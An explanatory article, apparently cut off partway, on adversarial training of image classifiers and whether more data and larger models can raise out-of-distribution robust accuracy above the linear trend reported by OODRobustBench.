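# Can adversarial training with more data and larger models lift out-of-distribution robustness above the linear trend?

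## Robust accuracy, distribution shift and the linear trend

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone has deliberately altered its input to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked versions of its training pictures, with new ones generated as it learns. Classifiers trained this way resist many attacks on pictures like those they learned from, but they lose much of that resistance when the pictures or the attacks are of a different kind. Researchers disagree about whether more training data and larger models can make up for this loss.

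### One attacked image

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a well-known example of an attack on an image classifier. GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then added a faint pattern that changed each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The altered picture is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly on purpose so that a model misclassifies it.

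To make the pattern, Goodfellow and his co-authors computed whether raising each pixel value would increase or decrease the model's error, then moved every value by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction. Such small changes matter because their effects add up. In a purely linear model with n input values and weights of average size m, moving every value by ε in the harmful direction changes the output by about ε × m × n. The change in output therefore grows with the number of pixels, which is large in a photograph, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same calculation to apply.

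Random noise mostly cancels out in that sum, so training on it gives little protection against attacks. In the same paper, a network trained normally on handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. Training with random noise of the same size on every pixel left the error at 86.2%. Training on attacked digits, with the attacks updated as the network changed, cut the error to 17.9%, though that network had nearly seven times as many units per layer.

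### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which is the set of changes an attacker may make. Without limits, an attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, and the classifier's new label would be correct. The two most common threat models differ in how they measure the size of a change.

An ℓ∞ (pronounced "L-infinity") bound limits how much an attacker can change any single value in an image. Under a bound of 8/255, each pixel's red, green and blue values may each change by at most 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, and all of them may change at once. An ℓ2 bound limits the overall size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value. Under this bound, the attacker can make small changes to many pixels or larger changes to a few.

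On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck, the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 threat models each allow changes that the other forbids. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. An attacker who moves every value by 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ bound, makes a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, far over the usual ℓ2 bound of 0.5. An attacker who stays within that ℓ2 bound can move a single value by 127/255, far over the ℓ∞ bound.

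The usual bounds on perturbation size are conventions. In *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) use 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 0.5 (ℓ2) for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet. They also assume that the attacker knows the model completely. The bounds are supposed to be small enough that the right label never changes, so a picture of a horse altered by 8/255 should still show a horse.

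### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula:

$$\min_{w}\;\underset{(x,y)\text{ from }D}{\mathrm{average}}\;\Bigl(\max_{\delta\text{ in }S}\;L_{w}(x+\delta,\;y)\Bigr)$$

Here x is a picture, y its correct label and δ a change to the picture. The loss L grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change in the threat model S that makes the loss largest. The formula averages this worst loss over pictures and labels drawn from a source D. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing weights w that keep the average as low as possible.

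If the expression were near zero, almost no allowed change to a picture from D would fool the model. This guarantee is strong, but it covers only changes in S to pictures from D.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which improves the attack in small steps. One step is:

$$\delta_{\text{new}}=\mathrm{proj}_{S}\Bigl(\delta_{\text{old}}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_{\delta}L_{w}(x+\delta_{\text{old}},\;y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

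*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical setting for CIFAR-10: a bound of 8/255, a random starting change within it, and ten steps of size α = 2/255. The panda attack was a version with only one step. For example, a pixel value might start 5/255 above its original. If the gradient (∇) shows that a higher value would raise the loss, the first step moves it to 7/255 above. The next step would take it to 9/255, which is over the bound, so the projection (proj) puts it back to 8/255. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign, in which case it moves down to 6/255. The other 3,071 values are updated in the same way at the same time.

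After the tenth step, the network trains on the attacked picture with the original label, and its weights shift a little. A change to the picture that caused an error under the old weights may not cause one under the new weights, so the attack must start again for each new batch of pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an iteration of ten-step adversarial training takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. That multiple applies on top of the extra compute needed for more data and larger models.

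To test whether PGD is a strong enough attack to train against, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which led them to conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This evidence has held up fairly well as a reason to train with PGD, but not as a reason to trust PGD for testing.

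### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly with no attack. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, even for networks with a single layer. In practice, testers run an attack and count the pictures the model still classifies correctly. The attack may miss a change that would have worked, so the published number is an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack can make the model look more robust than it is.

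Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how much published evaluations could overstate robust accuracy. They re-attacked 49 models from recent defence papers. Robust accuracy was more than 10 percentage points below the published figure for 13 of them, and more than 30 points below for 8. One CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under a version of PGD with the usual loss, but 0% under their full set of attacks.

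One cause of such failures is numerical rounding. When a model assigns its answer a probability close to 1, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein divided the output scores of one such model by a constant, which changes none of its decisions. PGD began to work again, which showed that the vanishing gradients had made the model look more robust than it was.

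AutoAttack runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, and one of these uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's outputs. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries random changes, keeping those that lower the model's score for the correct label. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Models with genuine adversarial training keep most of their measured robustness under AutoAttack. For the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry's group, robust accuracy fell from a published 47.04% to 44.04%.

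AutoAttack remains the accepted standard, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison has 75.28% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%. The robust model therefore fails on about a quarter of the test images under attack, even though the images come from the distribution it trained on and the attack is the type it trained against.

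### Two ways to leave familiar conditions

Those scores are in-distribution (ID), meaning that the test conditions match the training conditions. Out-of-distribution (OOD) scores come from test conditions that differ from those in training. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for robustness under such mismatches, distinguishes two kinds of mismatch.

Under dataset shift, the attack type stays the same but the pictures change, which changes the data distribution D in the min-max formula. For example, a model trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 might be tested on a picture of a horse with artificial fog added, attacked within the same 8/255. Adding blur or noise, or using new photographs from other sources, would also be a dataset shift.

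Under threat shift, the kind of picture stays the same but the attack changes, and so does S. The same model is still tested on clear pictures of horses, but the attacker may now change each pixel value by up to 12/255, or use StAdv, an attack that distorts the picture's geometry instead of adding to its pixel values.

Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy on the same pictures, because an attacker can always leave a picture unchanged. Under dataset shift, part of a drop in robust accuracy may come from the pictures being harder to classify even without an attack, as when fog obscures a horse. Threat shift doesn't change clean accuracy, so any drop in robust accuracy comes from the new attack.

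### Fitting the line

Models with good ID scores tend to have good OOD scores as well. To tell whether a model copes unusually well with a shift, we therefore have to account for ID scores when comparing OOD scores.

The standard procedure is to plot each model as a point, with its ID score on the horizontal axis and its OOD score on the vertical axis. A regression then fits the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. The slope is the predicted change in OOD score for each one-unit increase in ID score, and the intercept sets the line's height. R² is the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for. It is 1 when every point lies on the line and 0 when the ID score is useless as a linear predictor.

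Miller and colleagues had reported such trends in 2021 for the clean accuracy of ordinary classifiers. Li and colleagues plotted OOD robust accuracy against ID robust accuracy for hundreds of robust models and also found a linear trend under many shifts. Extending that line to an ID robust accuracy of 100% gives a predicted upper limit on OOD robust accuracy, which a model with perfect ID robustness would reach if the trend continues.

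### Effective robustness

The idea of scoring a model against such a line comes from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), a study of 204 ImageNet classifiers. It begins with two hypothetical models. One has 80% accuracy on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, and the other has 90% and 76%. Ranking them by shifted accuracy puts the second model ahead by one point, but hides that its accuracy fell by 14 points under the shift while the first model's fell by only 5.

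Their solution is effective robustness:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the trend line, which predicts acc₂ from acc₁. A model on the line has zero effective robustness, however accurate it is.

Adversarial effective robustness (AER) is a model's OOD robust accuracy minus the value the linear trend predicts from its ID robust accuracy. Effective robustness is the same difference for clean accuracy.

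Taori and colleagues fitted their line only to models without any special robustness treatment, so ρ measures what a treatment adds. The line for AER is fitted to adversarially trained models, because ordinary classifiers have almost no robust accuracy to plot. AER therefore measures how a model compares with other adversarially trained models, and it leaves out any benefit they all share.

To illustrate the measure, suppose the trend for some shift is OOD = 0.6 × ID + 2, with all scores in percent.

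| Invented model | ID robust accuracy | OOD predicted by the line | OOD measured | AER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| B: A's method, more data | 70 | 44 | 44 | 0 |
| C: new method | 50 | 32 | 38 | +6 |
| D: another new method | 30 | 20 | 24 | +4 |

Model B scores 12 points higher than model A under shift, but its AER is still zero because the line predicts the whole gain from its higher ID score. The gap between ID and shifted scores is also wider for B, at 26 points compared with 18 for A. Even a model with perfect ID robustness would reach only 62% under shift if it stayed on the line. Model C has the same ID score as A but scores 6 points higher under shift than the line predicts. Only models like C, which lie above the line, give any reason to think that the 62% limit could be wrong.

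A model with a positive AER can still have a lower OOD score than another model. Model D's AER is positive, but it scores 24% on foggy pictures and A scores 32%, so anyone who needs to classify such pictures should prefer A. Li and colleagues make the same caveat about their measure. Taori and colleagues found something similar when they tested clean accuracy on the worst frame from short stretches of video. On one such test, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but those built on ResNet-50, a common network design, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without adversarial training. They were more accurate than the trend predicted only because the prediction was low. A useful method has to raise the OOD score itself as well as the AER.

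More data and larger models can therefore help under shift in two ways. They can move a model up the line, as with B, or move it above the line, as with C. There are three views on the prospects for the second. One is that existing methods, even scaled up, cannot leave the linear trend and will stay under the upper limit it predicts. Another is that enough data and large enough models will deliver robustness under shift without a change of method. The third is that rising well above the trend will require new training methods.

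## The view that existing methods cannot leave the linear trend

According to this view, better loss functions, extra training images and larger networks have so far raised out-of-distribution robustness only about as much as the linear trend predicts, and more work of the same kind should have the same result.

The best evidence for the view comes from Li and colleagues. The maintainers of RobustBench had already noticed a linear trend, but only in 39 models and three shifts of CIFAR-10. The models were all ResNets or WideResNets (ResNets with wider layers). On the OODRobustBench website, Li's team objects that a linear trend in such a narrow sample is neither surprising nor reliable for prediction. Networks with similar designs and training might well fail in similar ways. To support a claim about existing methods in general, the trend has to hold across many designs, training methods and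 shifts.

### The models

OODRobustBench covers 706 models. Of these, 396 were trained on CIFAR-10 to resist ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, 239 on CIFAR-10 to resist ℓ2 attacks of 0.5, and 56 on ImageNet to resist ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255. The remaining 15 are CIFAR-10 models built to resist other kinds of attack or ordinary image corruption.

Only 187 of the models came from RobustBench or other published work. Li and colleagues trained the other 519. They took 20 network designs and trained up to 15 versions of each for each CIFAR-10 threat model, varying the batch size, the learning rate and other settings across four adversarial training methods. They then discarded models as clearly inferior if their clean accuracy and robust accuracy added up to less than 110 points.

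The overall trend does not depend on the models Li's team trained. When the team refitted the line for CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models using only the public ones, R² for dataset shift as a whole fell from 0.99 to 0.97. This check matters because we could learn little about the state of the art from a line produced by the team's hundreds of similar models. The public models use a wider range of methods and generally score higher.

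### The shifts and the attack

The benchmark tests dataset shift with two sources of unfamiliar pictures. One is a group of four "natural" test sets for each dataset, which contain new pictures of the same classes. For CIFAR-10, these are CIFAR10.1 and CIFAR10.2, new collections meant to resemble the original; CINIC, which draws on shrunken ImageNet photographs; and CIFAR10-R, which contains drawings, paintings and other renditions. For ImageNet, they are ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because ordinary classifiers misclassify them) and ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions and settings).

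The other source is artificial corruption of the original test pictures. The 15 types of corruption include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, fog, snow, frost and JPEG compression, and each has five levels of severity.

The paper's figure of 23 dataset shifts matches the 15 corruptions plus four natural test sets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. Only 19 of these apply to any one model, because each model is tested only on the natural test sets for its own dataset. Counting the five severity levels of each corruption separately gives 79 tests per model (4 + 15 × 5). One test on in-distribution images and six with unseen attacks bring the total to 86. Across 706 models, that gives the roughly 60,700 adversarial evaluations that the paper reports.

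Running AutoAttack that many times would have taken too much computation. Li and colleagues instead used MM5, an attack about 32 times faster that is designed to reduce the correct label's lead over the next most likely labels. They compared the two attacks on ID pictures for every public RobustBench model in the three set-ups, and the results generally differed by less than half a percentage point. For the two exceptions, they used a stronger version of MM5. The comparison supports the ID scores but is less direct evidence for the OOD scores, because a fast attack could in principle miss more weaknesses on foggy or noisy pictures than on clear ones.

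Li and colleagues compute a single score for dataset shift by averaging the four natural test sets, averaging the 75 corruption tests, and taking the mean of the two averages. Each natural test set therefore makes up an eighth of the score and each type of corruption a thirtieth, so CIFAR10-R, on which every model does badly, counts nearly four times as much as a corruption such as fog.

### How much robustness models lose

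Under dataset shift, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, 20 for the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 models and 27 for the ImageNet models. Some shifts caused much larger drops than others. For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, the average drop was 30 points under fog, 32 under changed contrast and 38 on CIFAR10-R.

Part of each loss comes from pictures that are harder to classify even without an attack. For the most robust CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model in the benchmark, the pictures it still classifies correctly under dataset shift are also easier to attack. Wang and colleagues published this model in 2023 under the name BDM, and trained it on a large supply of synthetic pictures. Under shift, its clean accuracy falls from 93.2% to 76.0%, and its robust accuracy falls from 70.7% to 44.4%. Of the pictures it classifies correctly without an attack, it still classifies about 76% correctly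 under attack when there is no shift, but only about 58% when there is.

More robust models lose more robustness under distribution shift. Li and colleagues compare the top and bottom models in their main table, which lose an average of 30 and 18 points across dataset shift and threat shift. Under dataset shift alone, the top model, BDM, loses 26.3 points, and the bottom model, a 2020 method that saves compute by training on one-step attacks, loses 18.0.

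On a straight line, each extra point of ID robust accuracy brings the same gain under shift, so the returns on ID robustness are low but constant. Li and colleagues' description of this pattern as "diminishing returns" is therefore not quite right. The more robust model also keeps a slightly larger share of its robustness under shift, 63% compared with 58%, and it loses more points because it starts with more. The pessimistic view needs only the weaker claim that the returns are too low to reach a good score before ID robustness can rise no further.

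### The line for CIFAR-10

For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, with all scores in percent, the fitted lines are:

$$\text{natural shifts:}\quad \text{OOD}=0.64\times\text{ID}-6.30\qquad(R^2=0.99)$$

$$\text{corruptions:}\quad \text{OOD}=0.79\times\text{ID}-4.16\qquad(R^2=0.98)$$

An R² of 0.99 is remarkably high for models that differ so much in design and training.

At 100% ID robust accuracy, the lines give 57.7% on natural shifts and 74.8% on corruptions. The mean of the two is 66%, the limit that Li and colleagues publish for dataset shift in this set-up. Weighting all 19 shifts equally would raise the limit to about 71%, because the corruptions, which are easier on average, would count for more. With either weighting, a model that resisted every attack on ordinary CIFAR-10 images would still fail on roughly three in ten shifted ones.

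BDM has the highest ID robust accuracy of all the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, at 70.7%. For a model with that accuracy, the same lines predict 38.9% on natural shifts and 51.7% on corruptions, for a mean of about 45.3%. BDM's measured score under dataset shift is 44.4%, so its AER is about −0.9. The published slopes have only two decimal places, which could change that figure by a few tenths, but the model clearly isn't above the line.

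The following table shows the calculation for five models in the benchmark. The models come from different years and use quite different ideas.

| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model | Main idea | ID robust accuracy | Predicted under dataset shift | Measured | AER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM (2023) | Synthetic pictures from a better generator | 70.7 | 45.3 | 44.4 | −0.9 |
| FDA (2021) | Improved data augmentation | 66.7 | 42.5 | 42.6 | +0.1 |
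| RST (2019) | Extra unlabelled photographs | 59.8 | 37.5 | 36.7 | −0.8 |
| TRADES (2019) | A loss that balances clean and robust accuracy | 52.6 | 32.4 | 31.6 | −0.8 |
| FBF (2020) | Cheap one-step attacks in training | 43.3 | 25.7 | 25.3 | −0.4 |

From TRADES to BDM, four years of research raised in-distribution robust accuracy by 18.1 points and robust accuracy under dataset shift by 12.8 points. That is 0.71 points under shift for each in-distribution point, which matches the slope of the overall linear trend, so the trend predicts essentially all of the improvement under shift.

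These five are not cherry-picked. The paper's main table lists 20 CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, and 19 of them have an AER between −1.5 and +1.5 by the same calculation. The exception, HAT, is about three points below the line.

### Whether clean accuracy explains the trend

The linear trend in robustness could merely reflect the linear trends in clean accuracy that Miller and colleagues had already found. Models that correctly classify more shifted images would then also withstand more attacks on those images.

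Li's team argues on the OODRobustBench website that a linear trend in clean accuracy gives no reason to expect one in robust accuracy, because the two usually trade off on in-distribution (ID) images. The CIFAR-10 data support this. Among the ℓ∞ models, ID clean accuracy accounts for only 12% of the variation in robust accuracy under dataset shift, whereas ID robust accuracy accounts for 99%.

On ImageNet, it is harder to say that robustness has a trend of its own, because clean and robust accuracy largely rise together. ID clean accuracy accounts for 75% of the variation in robust accuracy under dataset shift, though ID robust accuracy is still the better predictor, accounting for 96%.

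Adversarial training also seems to make models' accuracy more predictable when there is no attack. Among ordinary classifiers, clean accuracy on familiar CIFAR-10 pictures barely predicts clean accuracy on pictures with Gaussian or shot noise (random speckling). Among adversarially trained ones, R² for the same relationship is around 0.8. Li and colleagues suggest that noise hurts ordinary classifiers badly and to very different degrees, while adversarial training protects against much of the damage and so makes the models' performance more similar. The comparison is rough because they took the figures for ordinary classifiers from Miller's group, which had rescaled its accuracies to make the trends straighter. That rescaling should have favored the ordinary classifiers, but they were still far less predictable under noise.

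### The slope as a conversion rate

The slope of a line can be read as the gain in OOD robustness per unit gain in ID robustness, and for some shifts this gain is very small.

For fog on ImageNet, the fitted line has a slope of 0.12 and an intercept of −3.55, so a ten-point gain in ID robust accuracy brings only about 1.2 points in fog. A model with perfect ID robustness would have a robust accuracy of only about 8% in fog. The next table gives the lines for a range of shifts, with the limits calculated from the published slopes and intercepts.

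| Set-up | Shift | Slope | Intercept | R² | Predicted upper limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | Brightness | 0.98 | −2.69 | 0.99 | 95 |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | CIFAR10.2 | 0.88 | −9.13 | 0.99 | 79 |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | CINIC | 0.61 | −2.90 | 0.99 | 58 |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | Fog | 0.49 | −7.40 | 0.97 | 42 |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | CIFAR10-R | 0.25 | −4.60 | 0.93 | 20 |
| ImageNet ℓ∞ | ImageNet-V2 | 0.82 | −4.10 | 0.99 | 78 |
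| ImageNet ℓ∞ | ImageNet-R | 0.57 | −7.97 | 0.95 | 49 |
| ImageNet ℓ∞ | ObjectNet | 0.30 | −6.36 | 0.90 | 24 |
| ImageNet ℓ∞ | Fog | 0.12 | −3.55 | 0.83 | 8 |
| ImageNet ℓ∞ | ImageNet-A | 0.023 | −0.74 | 0.65 | 2 |

An average limit such as 66% therefore combines shifts with very different prospects. For changes in brightness, almost all of the gains from existing methods on in-distribution images carry over, so there is no obvious need for new methods. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of new photographs collected in much the same way as the old ones. The pessimistic view is strongest for shifts like fog, low contrast and artistic renditions, where large gains on in-distribution images lead to very little improvement.

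Gains in clean accuracy carry over to shifted data much better than gains in robust accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ set-up, the slope for dataset shift as a whole is 0.94 for clean accuracy and 0.71 for robust accuracy. The gap is very large for fog on ImageNet, where the slope for clean accuracy is about 1.2. Adversarially trained models that are better at recognizing clear photographs are also better at recognizing foggy ones, but they aren't much harder to fool in fog.

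### Limits in the three set-ups

The published limits for all three set-ups are as follows, together with the average losses.

| Set-up | Average loss under dataset shift (points) | Predicted limit under dataset shift (%) | Average loss under threat shift (points) | Predicted limit under threat shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | 18 | 66 | 18 | 52 |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ2 | 20 | 71 | 42 | 35 |
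| ImageNet ℓ∞ | 27 | 43 | 22 | 52 |

The 43% limit for ImageNet is the most discouraging figure for dataset shift, because ImageNet photographs are much closer to what a deployed classifier would see than the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10. The most robust ImageNet model in the benchmark uses Swin-L, a large transformer, and has 59.8% ID robust accuracy. It scores 23.6% under dataset shift, very close to the 23.5% that the linear trend predicts.

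In the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 set-up, the most robust model is up to two points above the trend. It also comes from BDM and has 85.0% ID robust accuracy. The line predicts about 59% under dataset shift, and the measured score is 60.8%. An advantage of that size matters little beside a limit of 71%, but it shows that the best models don't always fall on or below the line.

### Unseen attacks

Li and colleagues test threat shift with six attacks. Two are ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks whose bound or measure of size differs from the one used in training. PPGD and LPA limit the change with a learned measure of how similar two pictures look to a person. The other two are ReColor, which shifts a picture's colors, and StAdv.

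The CIFAR-10 ℓ2 models lose the most, at 42 points, partly because of the choice of attacks. These models were trained against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5. One of the unseen attacks doubles that bound, and another allows ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, whose ℓ2 length can be more than three times the training bound.

The evidence for a common line is much more mixed here than under dataset shift. In the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ set-up, R² is 0.98 when the attacker gets a larger ℓ∞ bound of 12/255, 0.83 for ReColor and 0.74 for the ℓ2 attack, but only 0.29 for PPGD, 0.10 for StAdv and 0.02 for LPA. A model's ID robust accuracy is therefore a good predictor of its robustness to a stronger version of the same attack, but barely predicts its robustness to LPA.

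The lines for those last three attacks are nearly flat and very low. At BDM's level of ID robustness, they predict robust accuracies of about 12% for PPGD, 9% for StAdv and 1% for LPA. This supports the claim that raising ID robustness has done little against these attacks. But models with the same ID score differ a good deal from one another, so these results don't show that the models are tied to a line. Li and colleagues themselves note that a predicted limit is only as accurate as the correlation behind it.

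Like the average for dataset shift, the 52% average in this set-up can mislead, because it mixes attacks that adversarially trained models mostly withstand with others that defeat nearly all of them. It also seems slightly too high. The line for ReColor gives about 117% at perfect ID robustness, which is impossible, and the published average appears to include that figure uncapped. With ReColor capped at 100%, the six lines average about 48%.

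### A model that fell off the line

A few models in the benchmark also depart from the linear trend under dataset shift, and the most striking of them fall below it. HAT (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) is a training method meant to reduce the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness. One HAT model has a respectable 60.9% ID robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its robust accuracy drops by 46 points under Gaussian noise (the average drop is 9), 43 under impulse noise (average 12) and 38 under shot noise (average 8).

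For a model with HAT's ID score, the line for Gaussian noise predicts a robust accuracy of about 46%, but HAT's measured score is around 15%. Li and colleagues rank HAT 22nd among the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models by ID robustness, but 57th by OOD robustness averaged over dataset and threat shift.

The ID score could not have predicted this collapse, and HAT may not be the cause. RobustBench has three other implementations of HAT, including one that also trains on synthetic images, and none of them collapses. Li and colleagues suspect something specific to this implementation or to how its training went. They saw similar but milder collapses in models trained with AutoAugment or IDBH, which automatically transform training images to add variety, and in models that follow a 2023 recipe for robust transformers. They did not identify the cause of any of these collapses.

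The outliers weaken the linear trend for noise. Among the public CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models alone, R² is only 0.54 for shot noise, 0.35 for Gaussian noise and 0.25 for impulse noise. The line still fits dataset shift as a whole because the three kinds of noise make up only a tenth of the overall score.

HAT partly supports the pessimistic view and partly weakens it. It is further evidence that ID robustness does not guarantee robustness elsewhere. But it also shows that the trend is a pattern across models, not a law they must follow, because an apparently minor difference in training moved one model 30 points below the line for a particular shift. The downward direction is discouraging, though it is easier to break something by accident than to improve it.

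### What Li and colleagues conclude

Li and colleagues write in their abstract that they "predict and verify" that existing methods are unlikely to reach high OOD robustness, and that novel methods are therefore needed. They base the prediction on extrapolating the linear trend. To verify it, they measured the AER of models that use techniques such as extra data, data augmentation, newer architectures and larger networks, and judged that most of these bring limited or no benefit.

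Li and colleagues conclude that existing methods are unlikely to exceed the linear trend, not that they cannot. A line that closely fits 706 models gives a good guess about the next similar model, but it doesn't establish that no existing method could do better. They identify several adversarial training methods with the potential to exceed the prediction, mostly against unseen attacks, and suggest combining adversarial training with techniques from research on OOD generalization. The methods they identify date from 2020 to 2023 and already existed when the paper appeared, so "existing methods" in their conclusion has to mean the usual ones.

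The claim that existing methods *cannot* leave the line is thus stronger than the paper's claim. For dataset shift, the paper's more modest claim has considerable support. Models from several years and with many designs follow the same trend, and the most robust ones in the two ℓ∞ set-ups are on the line or slightly below it. For unseen attacks outside the ℓp family, there is barely any linear trend.

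The newest models in the main table date from 2023, and newer ones have appeared since. The prediction that these will also stay on the line is easy to test, because Li and colleagues designed their software to load new RobustBench models as they appear and invite other researchers to submit models to the leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison has 75.28% robust accuracy on in-distribution images. If it stays on the line, its robust accuracy under dataset shift should be about 48.6%, only four points higher than BDM's. A score in the middle fifties would be hard to reconcile with the view.

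## The view that more data and larger models will be enough

The models behind the linear trend are small by the standards of modern AI. Swin-L, the most robust ImageNet model in OODRobustBench, has about 200 million parameters and was trained on 1.28 million photographs. Other researchers had by then built ordinary vision models with 22 billion parameters and trained image-and-text models on billions of images from the web. People who expect scale to solve the problem therefore doubt that we can learn much about adversarial training in general from Li's 706 models. They think the field has mostly studied the method at too small a scale, and that robust accuracy on both familiar and shifted images will keep rising as models and datasets grow.

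The complaint about toy scale is well founded. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, describe adversarial training as well studied on CIFAR and ResNets but unexplored on ImageNet with newer network designs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, make the same complaint and train a billion-parameter model on more than a billion images. Neither group claims that scale will close the gap under dataset shift. The optimistic view extrapolates that claim from how well scale has worked so far, much as the pessimistic view extrapolates from the linear trend.

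### More data for the same network

In 2019, Carmon and colleagues added unlabeled photographs to the CIFAR-10 training set. They used an ordinary classifier to predict the missing labels, then treated those predictions as correct during adversarial training. Their model reached 59.53% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255. Two years later, Gowal and colleagues used 100 million synthetic pictures from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, starting from pure noise. The best of their models reached 66.10%. In 2023, BDM, the model at the top of Li's CIFAR-10 ranking, reached 70.69% with half as many pictures from a better diffusion model.

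Croce and colleagues list AutoAttack results for two networks, each trained on several kinds of data, so we can compare the effect of the data on a fixed network. WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers, each ten times the standard width, and WideResNet-70-16 is deeper and wider. The figures are robust accuracies in percent.

| Training pictures | WideResNet-28-10 (36 million parameters) | WideResNet-70-16 (267 million parameters) |
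|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2020) | – | 57.14 |
| Plus extra photographs (2020) | 62.76 | 65.87 |
| Plus 100 million synthetic pictures (2021) | 63.38 | 66.10 |
| Plus 20 or 50 million better synthetic pictures (2023) | 67.31 | 70.69 |

The larger network gained 13.6 points between the first row and the last. Having seven times as many parameters added only about 3 points in any row. Training recipes also changed from year to year, so not all of the 13.6 points come from data.

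Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, changing only the share of synthetic pictures. They trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into small patches and relates every patch to every other. With CIFAR-10 pictures alone, its robust accuracy was 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack. It was 71.3% when half of the training pictures were synthetic, 73.8% when nine in ten were, and 73.6% when all were.

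These large gains come from images generated by a diffusion model trained to imitate CIFAR-10. Researchers rate such generators by how closely their output resembles the real pictures, so the network gets more examples of familiar conditions, and there is little reason to expect fog or paintings among them. It isn't surprising, then, that BDM moved a long way up the linear trend without rising above it.

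### Transformers on small pictures

WideResNets had long held the top places on CIFAR-10. Vision transformers tend to overfit on small datasets, learning details of the training pictures that don't carry over to new ones. Synthetic data largely removed this handicap. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer, ViT-B/2, on the 50 million synthetic pictures that BDM had used, for the same 2,000 epochs. It reached 71.31% under AutoAttack, slightly above BDM's 70.69%, with a third of the parameters.

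They also had to replace the standard optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, because with it the same transformer reached only 75% clean accuracy. The new optimizer raised a WideResNet's robust accuracy only from 67.31% to 67.42%, so the optimizer alone can't explain the transformer's lead.

Wu and colleagues then scaled up in two ways. Switching to ViT-L/2, which has three and a half times as many parameters, raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.17%. Training the smaller network three times as long raised it from 71.31% to 72.52%. The larger network trained for 10,000 epochs reached 74.97%, with a clean accuracy of 95.76%. Longer training therefore improved robust accuracy more than a larger network did, at least over this range.

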